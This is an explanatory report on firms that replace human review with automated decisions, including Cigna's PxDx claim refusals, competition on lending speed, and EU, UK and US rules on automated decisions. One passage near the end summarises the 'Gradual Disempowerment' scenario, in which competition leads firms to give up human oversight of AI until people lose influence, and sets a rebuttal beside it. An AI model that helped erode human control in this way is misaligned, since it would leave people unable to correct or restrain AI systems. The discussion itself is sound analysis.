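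In a longer statement, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that refusals from the process make up less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 refusals in those two months. If those refusals were 6% of the claims in the process, Cigna put 5 million claims through PxDx and paid 4.7 million of them. That supports Cigna's point that the system speeds up payment for most people, but it doesn't show how carefully doctors looked at the claims they refused.

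Cigna also said that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that it doesn't profit from refusing claims. But Muney was certain that PxDx had improved the company's profits. Both could be partly right about who gained from the savings, since an insurer that lowers its clients' costs may win more clients.

The argument over the word "algorithm" matters less, because a doctor who signs without looking adds no judgment whether the system uses a fixed rule or AI. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though Cigna is right to distinguish it from AI.

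#### The lawsuit

Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. They allege that Cigna promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, then left the decision to PxDx. Cigna denies wrongdoing. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

On March 31, 2025, the court issued the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would break the law. Judge Dale Drozd therefore made no finding about how long Cigna's doctors spent on claims. He ruled on three kinds of legal claim:

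| Legal claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly refused benefits that the members' plans covered | Dismissed, because the members had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the benefits |
| Cigna breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms | Could proceed for three of the six members |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Could proceed for two of the six |

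The other three members could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna gave evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims and they offered no evidence to the contrary. Another member had waited too long to sue under the California law.

On the breach of duty claim, Cigna argued that a medical director did make the decisions, because its doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected this, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain language. On the California claim, he noted the allegation that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the software.

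Both sides restated their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed that May. The members accuse Cigna's doctors of "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. If so, the doctors did more than sign, but they still may not have seen anything in the patient's file that the codes left out.

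According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. Only two members were still named as plaintiffs. The two sides proposed a deadline of October 29, 2026 for the members to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. On that timetable, no court will have decided by the end of 2026 whether the allegations are true.

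### When cost is a good reason

Saving money on review can be a good reason to automate. An $8 review costs the lender 0.08% of a $10,000 loan, but 8% of a $100 loan. If the borrower repays the $100 after a month, the lender has to charge the equivalent of 96% annual interest to recover the $8, and more to cover defaults. A lender that had to review every such loan might reasonably stop offering them, and some of its customers would have to go back to a moneylender.

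Small insurance policies have the same problem. If a policy costs $20 a year and one customer in ten makes a claim, handling claims at $44 each uses an average of $4.40 of every premium, while handling them at $14 each uses $1.40. The insurer could use the $3 difference to lower the price or cover more, or it could keep the money. Customers can't tell which from a promise of instant payment.

Muney made a similar case for PxDx. When insurers pay for unnecessary tests because refusing them is too expensive, they eventually pass the cost on to the people and employers who buy insurance. A cheap way to refuse such claims would therefore benefit everyone, as long as it rarely refused tests that patients needed. That condition is hard to meet, and a firm can't check it by counting appeals if it expects 95% of people not to appeal.

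The public can also openly debate whether to accept less careful decisions in return for lower prices. In the Cigna ruling, Drozd observed that California's rule stops people from buying insurance in which someone other than a licensed health professional judges medical necessity "in exchange for a lower premium". Some people might have wanted that cheaper policy, but the state decided not to allow it, and anyone who disagrees can argue about whether the protection is worth the higher price.

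When firms present a cost decision as a time limit, for example by saying that nobody could review a case in ten seconds, they leave applicants nothing to discuss. If a lender says instead that reviewing the unclear cases would cost 64 cents per application, or $3.20 for each loan it makes, the applicant can ask why it doesn't add $3.20 to the price.

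## When competitors are faster

A lender may be willing to charge an extra $3.20 per loan for human review but still refuse to make applicants wait for it. The lender can argue that while a reviewer reads the file, the applicant will borrow from a rival that answers at once. This argument requires only that enough applicants take the first offer they get, so a lender can make it even if it thinks review improves its decisions and knows that few of its customers need the money tonight.

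### Two lenders and 1,000 borrowers

Suppose two lenders compete for 1,000 borrowers, each of whom will take one loan. A lender that uses human review answers in an hour and earns $40 per loan after paying its reviewers. A lender that lets software decide alone answers in ten seconds and earns $32, because more of its borrowers default. If the lenders are equally fast, they get 500 borrowers each. If only one is instant, it gets 700. Their profits are then:

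| | Lender B reviews | Lender B decides instantly |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender A reviews** | A $20,000, B $20,000 | A $12,000, B $22,400 |
| **Lender A decides instantly** | A $22,400, B $12,000 | A $16,000, B $16,000 |

A earns $2,400 more by deciding instantly if B reviews, and $4,000 more if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both drop review and each earns $16,000 instead of $20,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only one lender brings back its reviewers, its profit falls to $12,000, and if the two agree to slow down together, they may break competition law.

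The argument holds for these numbers but not for all. The first lender to go instant gains only if it gets more than 625 of the 1,000 borrowers. If it gets 550, it earns $17,600 and would do better to keep its reviewers. A lender that cites competition should therefore know how many customers it would lose by taking an hour to decide.

If instant loans earn less than $28.57 each, a lender loses money by switching first, even with 700 borrowers. If they earn more than $40 each, there is no dilemma, because both lenders are better off without review.

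The fast lender also tends to attract people the careful lender has refused. Ten extra defaults at $400 each would cost it $4,000, which is more than the $2,400 it gained by being faster. Economists call this the winner's curse, since a lender may win a borrower only because a better-informed rival refused them.

Referring only the unclear cases to a person changes the calculation most. In the earlier example, a lender's software could settle 92% of applications with confidence. If the same is true of these borrowers, only 40 of a lender's 500 would wait for a person. In the table, a slow lender with a fast rival loses 40% of its borrowers. If 40% of those 40 leave, the lender loses 16 loans worth $640 in profit, rather than 200 loans worth $8,000. Competition may be a good reason to answer easy cases instantly, but it is a much weaker reason to answer unclear ones instantly.

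### When a race for speed is wasteful

The table counts only the lenders' profits. When both lenders go instant, they lose $8,000 between them, or $8 per borrower, and each borrower gets an answer about an hour sooner. If the thousand borrowers were all homeowners who save 34 cents an hour by refinancing, they would gain about $340 in total, far less than the lenders lose.

The hour is worth far more to the courier who loses $120 by missing the garage's last slot. If 67 of the 1,000 borrowers stood to lose that much, their gains from a faster decision would cover the lenders' $8,000. This comparison is rough, because a default moves money from the lender to the borrower as well as damaging the borrower's credit record. But it shows why the same race can be wasteful for mortgages and useful for emergency loans.

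Customers also gain when a firm removes unnecessary delays, as the online mortgage lenders did. But once a lender has eliminated the queues and the paperwork, it can save more time only by cutting the review itself. The early gains in speed are therefore likely to help customers more than the later ones, and to reduce accuracy less.

Economic models differ on whether competition makes lenders too careless. In a model by the economist Inderst, loan officers must work to find new applicants. The model suggests how competition could push lending standards too low, and why stronger competition may lead banks to adopt credit scoring sooner. A bank that relies on scores can pay its officers well for bringing in business without tempting them to approve bad loans. This gives a bank under competitive pressure a reason to remove its officers' judgment even if no customer is in a hurry.

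In *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards*, Fishman, Parker and Straub (2020) describe how banks can be too careful. Each bank in their model decides whether to pay to screen out unprofitable borrowers. Rejected applicants then apply elsewhere, which leaves other banks with riskier applicants and more reason to screen. Each bank ignores the costs it imposes on the others, so together they may screen too much. In that case, slightly less screening could be an improvement.

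### Faster loans in Spain

*Screening and Loan Origination Time* (Bedayo, Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) uses the Spanish central bank's credit register to measure how long banks took to grant loans to businesses between 2002 and 2016. Banks were faster in booms, which the paper identifies by calm stock markets. Weakly capitalized banks took an average of 60 days to lend to risky firms in bad times and 46 days in good times.

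Competition seems to have made only a small difference to this pattern. When market volatility fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount), approval times fell by 3.7% on average, and by 4.0% in areas with one standard deviation more competition. On a 50-day approval, those reductions save 44 and 48 hours. A bank's capital mattered more. Approval times fell by 4.9% at banks with less capital, which have less of their owners' money to lose.

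Bedayo and colleagues found that approving a loan three months sooner was associated with a 4.5% increase in defaults. Safer firms usually get quicker answers, which would tend to hide any harm from deciding quickly, so the researchers also looked at the Christmas period, when banks had holidays and parties coming up and decided faster. The results were similar. Firms that borrow at Christmas might be unusual, but the researchers found no difference in the characteristics they could observe.

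The damage also reached people outside the banks. Banks whose approvals had been one standard deviation faster before the 2008 crisis were 12.4% more likely to get into serious trouble afterwards, a category that included public bailouts. The two-lender example covers the lenders' profits and the borrowers' time but leaves out what taxpayers might pay.

These banks took weeks, so the study can't show what happens when a lender goes from an hour to ten seconds. The researchers think the banks sped up partly by screening less, whereas the American online mortgage lenders had better technology and fewer defaults. The way a lender became faster is therefore more informative than its speed.

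### Races in share trading

Researchers have measured competition on speed most precisely in share trading, where a race can last a few millionths of a second. Suppose a trading firm posts a quote, or standing offer, to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00 each. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, showing every trader that the shares are now worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while its rivals try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so a rival whose message arrives first makes £20, even if it is only a microsecond ahead.

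If the firm that posted the quote competes with five equally fast firms, it has a one-in-six chance of cancelling the quote in time. To cover its losses, it offers slightly worse prices to everyone, including pension funds for which microseconds don't matter. Every firm also has a reason to spend more on speed, even though none of the fast firms is ahead once they all use the same technology. In 2010 a company opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area that had cost about $300 million and saved traders about three thousandths of a second on a round trip.

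Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and processes them together at a single price. The firm with the outdated quote would usually have time to withdraw it. If it didn't, its rivals would have to outbid each other for the shares, and the price would rise to about £10.02, so being first would gain them nothing. A lead of ten microseconds would help only if the news came so late that the faster message made the auction and the slower one missed it. With a tenth of a second between auctions, that would happen about one time in 10,000.

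*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how often such races happen, using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary trading records show only the winners, but these messages included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so they also showed who had lost. There were an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. The races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner was typically five to ten microseconds ahead. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after a loser's, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

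The average race was worth only about £2, but races across the index added up to roughly £100,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that races in stock markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year.

#### Objections to slowing the market

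Romero (2015) notes in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of high-frequency trading argue it makes markets more efficient and buying and selling easier. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has reduced costs overall. But most of the reduction seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. So even if investors gained a great deal from that change, they may have gained very little from cutting the last few microseconds off trading times.

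The estimates also have limits. The 17% was calculated rather than observed, because the London exchange hadn't switched to batch auctions, and the $5 billion is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. Budish, who proposed the auctions, also helped measure the problem. If only one exchange introduced the auctions, it might lose traders to one that kept continuous trading, just as a slow lender might lose borrowers to a faster one.

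Lending differs from these races in two ways. A trader who reacts a microsecond sooner uses the same public information as everyone else, but a lender that cuts its response time from an hour to ten seconds loses whatever a reviewer might have found, so a race between lenders could do more harm. Lenders also have more freedom to wait than traders do. The first trader takes the whole profit, while the slow lender in the two-lender example still gets 300 borrowers.

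### Rules that make everyone wait

An exchange can slow all its traders at once, but slowing all lenders usually takes a law. Under a Finnish rule from 2010, someone who takes out a small loan late at night has to wait until 7 a.m. for the money. Florida makes payday borrowers wait 24 hours after repaying one loan before they take another, and a shared database stops them from borrowing from a different lender in the meantime. When American homeowners refinance with a new lender, federal law generally gives them three business days to cancel, and the lender can't release the money until that time has passed.

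The effects of these rules are hard to isolate. Finland, for example, capped the cost of small loans three years later. The Mexican study gives more direct evidence that a wait can reduce defaults, though no law imposed that delay. None of these rules requires a person to review the application, but they remove one excuse for not doing so, because no rival can pay out sooner.

#### Suspicious bank payments in the UK

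Many British bank payments arrive within seconds, and a bank normally has to deliver them by the end of the next business day. This deadline was a problem when a bank suspected a fraudster had talked a customer into sending money. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* announced that banks would be able to delay suspicious payments for another 72 hours.

The power to delay suspicious payments took effect on October 30, 2024. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank can use it only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the next business day and needs more time to question the customer or another relevant person. Most payments still go through instantly, but the bank can hold the few that look suspicious long enough for an employee to call the customer, who may by then have begun to doubt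 the fraudster's story.

Some payment firms disliked the change. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry*, Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments predicted unintended consequences and argued that consumers would lose the most. A wrongly delayed payment could hurt someone completing a house purchase that day.

Losses from this kind of fraud have since fallen by £73 million a year, with about 35,000 fewer cases, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026). But the review attributes the fall to a different rule, which began three weeks before the delay power and makes banks reimburse most victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) evaluates reimbursement and the publication of banks' fraud figures, but not the delay power. The two rules may well work together,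 since a bank that has to pay for the fraud has a good reason to call the customer.

#### Credit at British checkouts

The UK has also changed the rules for interest-free "buy now, pay later" loans. This lending grew from £60 million in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024, mostly outside the ordinary rules for consumer credit. Since July 15, 2026, lenders have had to check whether a borrower can afford each loan, even one under £50. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, sets out the rules and their expected costs in *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026).

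The check doesn't always have to be slow or thorough. The lender doesn't have to estimate a customer's income and spending if there is obviously no serious risk that they will be unable to repay, perhaps because they have repaid similar loans, but it may have to if they have recently missed payments. The FCA assumes that software will make these assessments and that each additional one will therefore cost almost nothing, unless the lender needs to consult a credit bureau, which costs 22p each time. It expects 856 million credit bureau inquiries over ten years, for about 2.6 billion purchases.

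The regulator forecasts much larger losses from lower sales:

| Who loses | Reason | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Fewer fees from shops | £929 million |
| Lenders | Fewer late fees from borrowers | £243 million |
| Lenders | Cost of following the rules | £204 million |
| Shops | Lost profit on sales | £1,367 million |

Shops should also save £582 million in fees when customers pay in other ways, which reduces their net loss to £785 million. Borrowers keep the late fees that lenders lose. All of these figures are forecasts, and the rules are too recent for their effects on sales or missed payments to be known.

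Norman (2026), in *A £3bn reckoning that will reshape buy now, pay later*, reports that the large lenders nevertheless welcomed regulation. This fits the prisoner's dilemma, because a lender risks less by checking its customers more carefully once its rivals have to do the same. But large firms may also welcome rules that are harder for small ones to afford, and the three biggest lenders have more than 90% of the market. The law still exempts shops that offer their own interest-free credit, and one lender complained to the FCA that large retailers could use this to undercut regulated firms.

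The industry wants to handle the extra check with more automation. In Payment Expert's *UK BNPL regulation* (2026), Kristaps Zips of the payments company payabl. argues that AI can analyse transactions in real time and support better approvals without "extra friction at checkout". If he is right, the new rules will make lenders more careful without giving them a reason to involve a person. Another executive quoted there, Alastair Douglas of TotallyMoney, worries that people who can no longer get this credit will turn to illegal lenders.

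### Ten seconds by law

The European Union has turned a commercial speed that was once a selling point into a legal requirement. Its Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in March 2024, requires an instant payment in euros to arrive within ten seconds at any time of day or night. Banks in the euro area had to be able to receive these payments by January 2025 and send them by October 2025, and they can't charge more for them than for ordinary transfers.

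Competition alone had been slow to produce instant transfers, because a bank can't send money in ten seconds unless the recipient's bank can receive it that quickly. In early 2022 only about 11% of euro transfers were instant. Forcing every bank to be fast therefore gave customers a service that no single bank could have offered.

A ten-second limit leaves no time for a person to examine a payment, so lawmakers moved some checks outside the limit. The bank has to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer confirms the payment. It also checks its customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of checking every instant payment. If its software flags a payment as possible fraud, the bank can reject the payment but can't hold it for an hour while an employee investigates.

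The rule is a poor precedent for instant loans. A customer who makes a payment has already decided to send their own money, but a lender still has to judge whether the borrower will repay.

### Competition and the loss of human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same pressure to spread well beyond lending. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that as AI gets better at business decisions, companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to those that give it up. Firms that expect to automate a job also have less reason to train people for it, which makes the change harder to reverse. The fully automated lenders that had no underwriters to call on in the pandemic are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover, partly because companies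 would use their growing wealth to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The two-lender example supports the first step, but only when speed wins enough customers and review earns too little to make up for losing them. The later steps are predictions, and instant lending is little evidence for or against them, since people still write the lenders' policies and can change them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as though it developed by its own logic and society did not respond. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the conflict, organized resistance and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse it. Lending has examples of both kinds of feedback. The Chinese lender put its loan officers back in charge of final decisions while competition was increasing, and Britain regulated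 checkout credit after seeing the risks of such easy borrowing. But Britain took five years to do so after announcing its plans, and its rules rely on software to make the checks.

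## What the law accepts as a reason to decide without a human

In the European Union, neither pressure from faster rivals nor speed on its own is a legal ground for a lender to drop human review. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. A firm that gives a commercial deadline as its reason has to fit that reason into one of the article's exceptions.

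### The general rule and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A lender can't get around the rule by having an employee click "confirm". In guidelines from February 2018, the EU's privacy regulators wrote that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

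Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, even after an instant refusal.

A lender can ask for consent to an automated decision by adding a box to the application form. But under the GDPR people must give consent freely, and an applicant who can't apply without ticking the box has little choice. The lender would have a much stronger case if applicants could choose between a decision by software now and one by a loan officer later. Lenders that don't offer such a choice mostly have to argue that automation is necessary for the contract.

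### What "necessary" means when a firm pleads speed

Under the 2018 guidelines, a high volume of cases can make automation necessary. In their example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. But a firm has to show that automation is necessary, and it isn't if the firm could reach the same goal by other effective means that intrude less on people's privacy.

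The regulators are less receptive to speed as a reason. Discussing the similar test for using personal data under a contract at all, they listed faster decisions among firms' reasons for automating, but said such reasons alone are "not always sufficient". This wording implies that speed may sometimes be enough, but doesn't specify when.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" strictly in a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data for advertising. Meta had to show that the processing was "objectively indispensable" to the main subject matter of its contract with users, not just useful. The case concerned a different article of the GDPR, but a court would probably start from a similar reading of Article 22.

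Whether automation is necessary then depends largely on how a lender describes its goal. A person can decide whether to lend, but only software can do it in ten seconds. If a lender could define its goal as giving a ten-second answer, it could make automation necessary just by advertising that speed. The Meta test counts against this, because the main subject of a loan contract is money now in return for repayment later, and an applicant who waits an hour still gets that.

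Credit at the checkout is a harder case, because a lender could argue that customers are buying immediate credit and that a loan the next day is a different product. The argument is weak when the customer is buying a sofa that takes weeks to arrive, but stronger when they take the purchase home with them.

Volume is probably a better argument than speed for a lender that can't afford to have a person review every application. But that argument covers only the applications its software can decide reliably. If the lender can afford to have a person review the unclear ones, it would struggle to show that it had no effective alternative to automating those decisions.

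### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders often base their decisions on a score that another company calculates. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sold a lender a woman's score, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

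On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is low. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the credit bureau wouldn't have to explain the score to applicants, and the bank wouldn't be able to.

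The ruling makes it harder for a firm to comply by adding a person at the end of the process. If loan officers nearly always follow the score, the decision has in effect been made before they open the file. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm needs an exception even if the applicant never objects. It did not decide whether instant lending is "necessary", and it left the German court to examine whether German law authorized the scoring.

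In February 2025 the Court added a right to a usable explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

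In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a man with a good credit score and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank gave him general information about its scoring and would not explain his own case. He couldn't tell whether the software had made a mistake, so the refusal was difficult to contest.

Hamburg's authority announced a similar fine of €492,000 in September 2025. A financial company's software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company had not properly explained the refusals when the customers asked.

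Both authorities punished firms for failing to explain their decisions, not for automating them, so the cases don't settle whether a promise of instant credit makes automation necessary. They do show that the need for a fast decision doesn't excuse a failure to explain it afterwards. The firms had the full time the law allows to answer customers' questions, and they still didn't give adequate reasons.

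In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal used discrimination law to bar a credit company from a scoring practice, and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company had refused a man credit for an online purchase based on statistics about people of his sex, language, age and place of residence, without assessing his own income or finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

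### The dispute over "necessary"

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle the meaning of "necessary" as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's rules on data. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would let firms use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

A change to the GDPR needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Council first rejected the idea and then partly restored it:

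| Text | Article 22 | Recital 38, in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Contract exception applies even if a person could decide | Explains the change |
| Council draft, February 2026 | No change to current law | Deleted |
| Council draft, April 2026 | Amended, but with the same three exceptions | Restored: automation need not be the only way to decide |

The February draft was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The Council's note on the April draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that several governments had asked for a compromise on Article 22. The compromise keeps the existing prohibition and exceptions but puts the Commission's reading of "necessary" in a preamble recital. By May, the recital also mentioned people's right not to be subject to automated decisions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus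 Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

#### Where the proposal stands

The Council of the EU had planned to agree its position in June. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note from June 22, lists the last changes to the draft, none of which concerns Article 22. But Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association that welcomed the delay.

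The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments reached agreement on October 21, 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany reportedly objected to the rules on cookies. Rudl's article and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* both focus on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data, and neither mentions another change of course on automated decisions. The April compromise has therefore probably survived, but a firm that hopes to rely on it should check both Article 22 and recital 38 in the agreed text.

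Parliament has yet to settle its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related rules on electronic privacy, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. The political camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Rudl reports that Parliament expects to agree in February, which would be 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only then, so for now lenders have to follow the existing Article 22.

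#### The arguments for and against

Business groups welcomed the Commission's reading as protection against overly broad interpretations of Article 22. Their argument has some merit, because a person could in principle decide any loan application. If "necessary" meant that only software could make the decision, no lender could use the contract exception, and lawmakers presumably didn't write an exception that never applies. Under the Commission's reading, a refused applicant would also keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

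EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed the February deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and urged the Council not to reopen the question. EDRi argued that the Commission's change could make automated decisions easier to justify whenever a contract is involved. BEUC, Europe's main consumer federation, argues more broadly in its position paper *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that simplification should not be "a cover for deregulation".

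EDRi's worry is reasonable because the new reading could make the word "necessary" almost meaningless. Every loan contract requires a decision about whether to lend. If it doesn't matter that a person could make that decision, almost any lender could pass the test. Under the Commission's recital, firms should use the less intrusive method when several automated ones work equally well, but that comparison covers only automated methods, while the 2018 guidelines compare them with any effective alternative, which can include a person.

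A regulator could take a workable position between the two by asking whether a person could practically make the decision, given the number of cases and how soon the customer really needs an answer. The contract exception would then cover thousands of routine small loans, but a lender would still have to explain why it couldn't refer a difficult case to someone for an hour. Neither the current text nor the Council's April compromise spells this out.

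The Council moved the new reading into a recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which criticizes the Council for weakening the Commission's reforms, points out that recitals can guide interpretation but aren't binding as articles are. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital can't justify departing from the article. A lender could cite recital 38 to explain what "necessary" means, but an applicant could reply that this reading leaves the word without meaning, and the Court might well have to decide.

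If the lender won, it would no longer need to argue that the decision had to be fast. It could automate a decision that was part of making a contract even if the customer would happily wait a week for it.

### Review on request for EU borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives many borrowers a right to human review even if the lender satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR. It was adopted in October 2023 and has applied since November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many interest-free "buy now, pay later" loans, but not mortgages. Borrowers get these rights through national laws, so lenders have to check each country's version.

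The right applies whenever a lender's assessment of whether someone can repay "involves" automated processing of personal data. That is broader than Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer reads a score before deciding, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the applicant can still rely on the directive.

If an applicant asks, the lender must clearly explain the assessment to them, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. The applicant can then state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. When a lender refuses an application after automated processing, it must tell the applicant about this right and how to contest the result.

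The directive doesn't stop a lender from refusing someone in ten seconds to meet a commercial deadline, but it lets the applicant ask for a slower second decision. That may be enough for a person who missed three payments while in hospital, provided the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome. It is less useful to someone who needed the money that night, or who assumes the computer must be right and never asks for a review.

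### Britain drops the necessity test

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026. For most decisions, a firm no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but it can usually rely on its legitimate business interests.

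The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. An insurer that reads medical records to decide a claim may therefore face tighter limits than a lender that reads a credit file.

In return, firms must provide safeguards for every significant decision that software makes alone. They must give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so adding a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt a firm from these duties.

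A British lender can thus make instant decisions on ordinary credit data without having to justify its deadline. A firm that automates to save money therefore has no reason to pretend that it was short of time. But regulators also lose an occasion to ask whether a person could have done the job, so protection depends more on applicants knowing and using their rights.

### American rules on refusing health claims

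US federal credit law entitles a refused applicant to the reasons for the refusal, but gives no general right to have a person reconsider it. Several states go further for health insurance and require a clinician to make certain refusals.

Since January 1, 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still use software to gather records or approve treatment.

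A 2025 Texas law bars organizations that review treatment requests for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". It applies to health plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026. The law still allows software to help with administration and fraud detection.

An Arizona law in force since July 1, 2026 deals more directly with nominal review. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. Insurers that obey the law can't have directors sign refusals in batches, a practice former employees described at Cigna.

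None of these states accepts the insurer's own deadline as a reason to skip the clinician. An insurer can approve a scan in three seconds, but a clinician has to review the request before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Urgent requests still have legal time limits of days or hours, so the insurer has to employ enough clinicians to meet them.

States generally can't apply these laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, and most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans. A patient in Phoenix may therefore have the right to a medical director's individual review while a neighbor with a card from the same insurer does not. The laws are also too new for anyone to know whether clinicians now read the files more carefully or merely record that they did.

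### Refusals, approvals and requests

The rules differ most in when a person has to become involved:

| Rule | Can software refuse alone? | Can software approve alone? | Can the customer ask for human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only under an exception | Only under an exception | Yes, if the firm relies on contract or consent |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, if Article 22 allows it | Yes, if Article 22 allows it | Yes, even if a person also took part |
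| UK rules since February 2026 | Usually | Usually | Yes, if software decided alone |
| California, Texas and Arizona health laws | Not on grounds of medical necessity | Generally yes | Through the usual appeals |

These rules all depend on a person who can actually change the result, so a firm gains little by adding someone who only signs. A promise to answer within seconds is not enough on its own, under any of them, to justify deciding without a human. Even the British rules, which no longer require a firm to justify automating most decisions, give the customer a way to get a person involved afterwards.

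The American laws protect even a patient who never complains, because a clinician reviews the case before the refusal. Review on request is much cheaper, because the firm pays only when somebody asks. But perhaps few customers will ask, just as Cigna expected few of its patients to, and a borrower who can try another lender in two minutes may be even less likely to ask.

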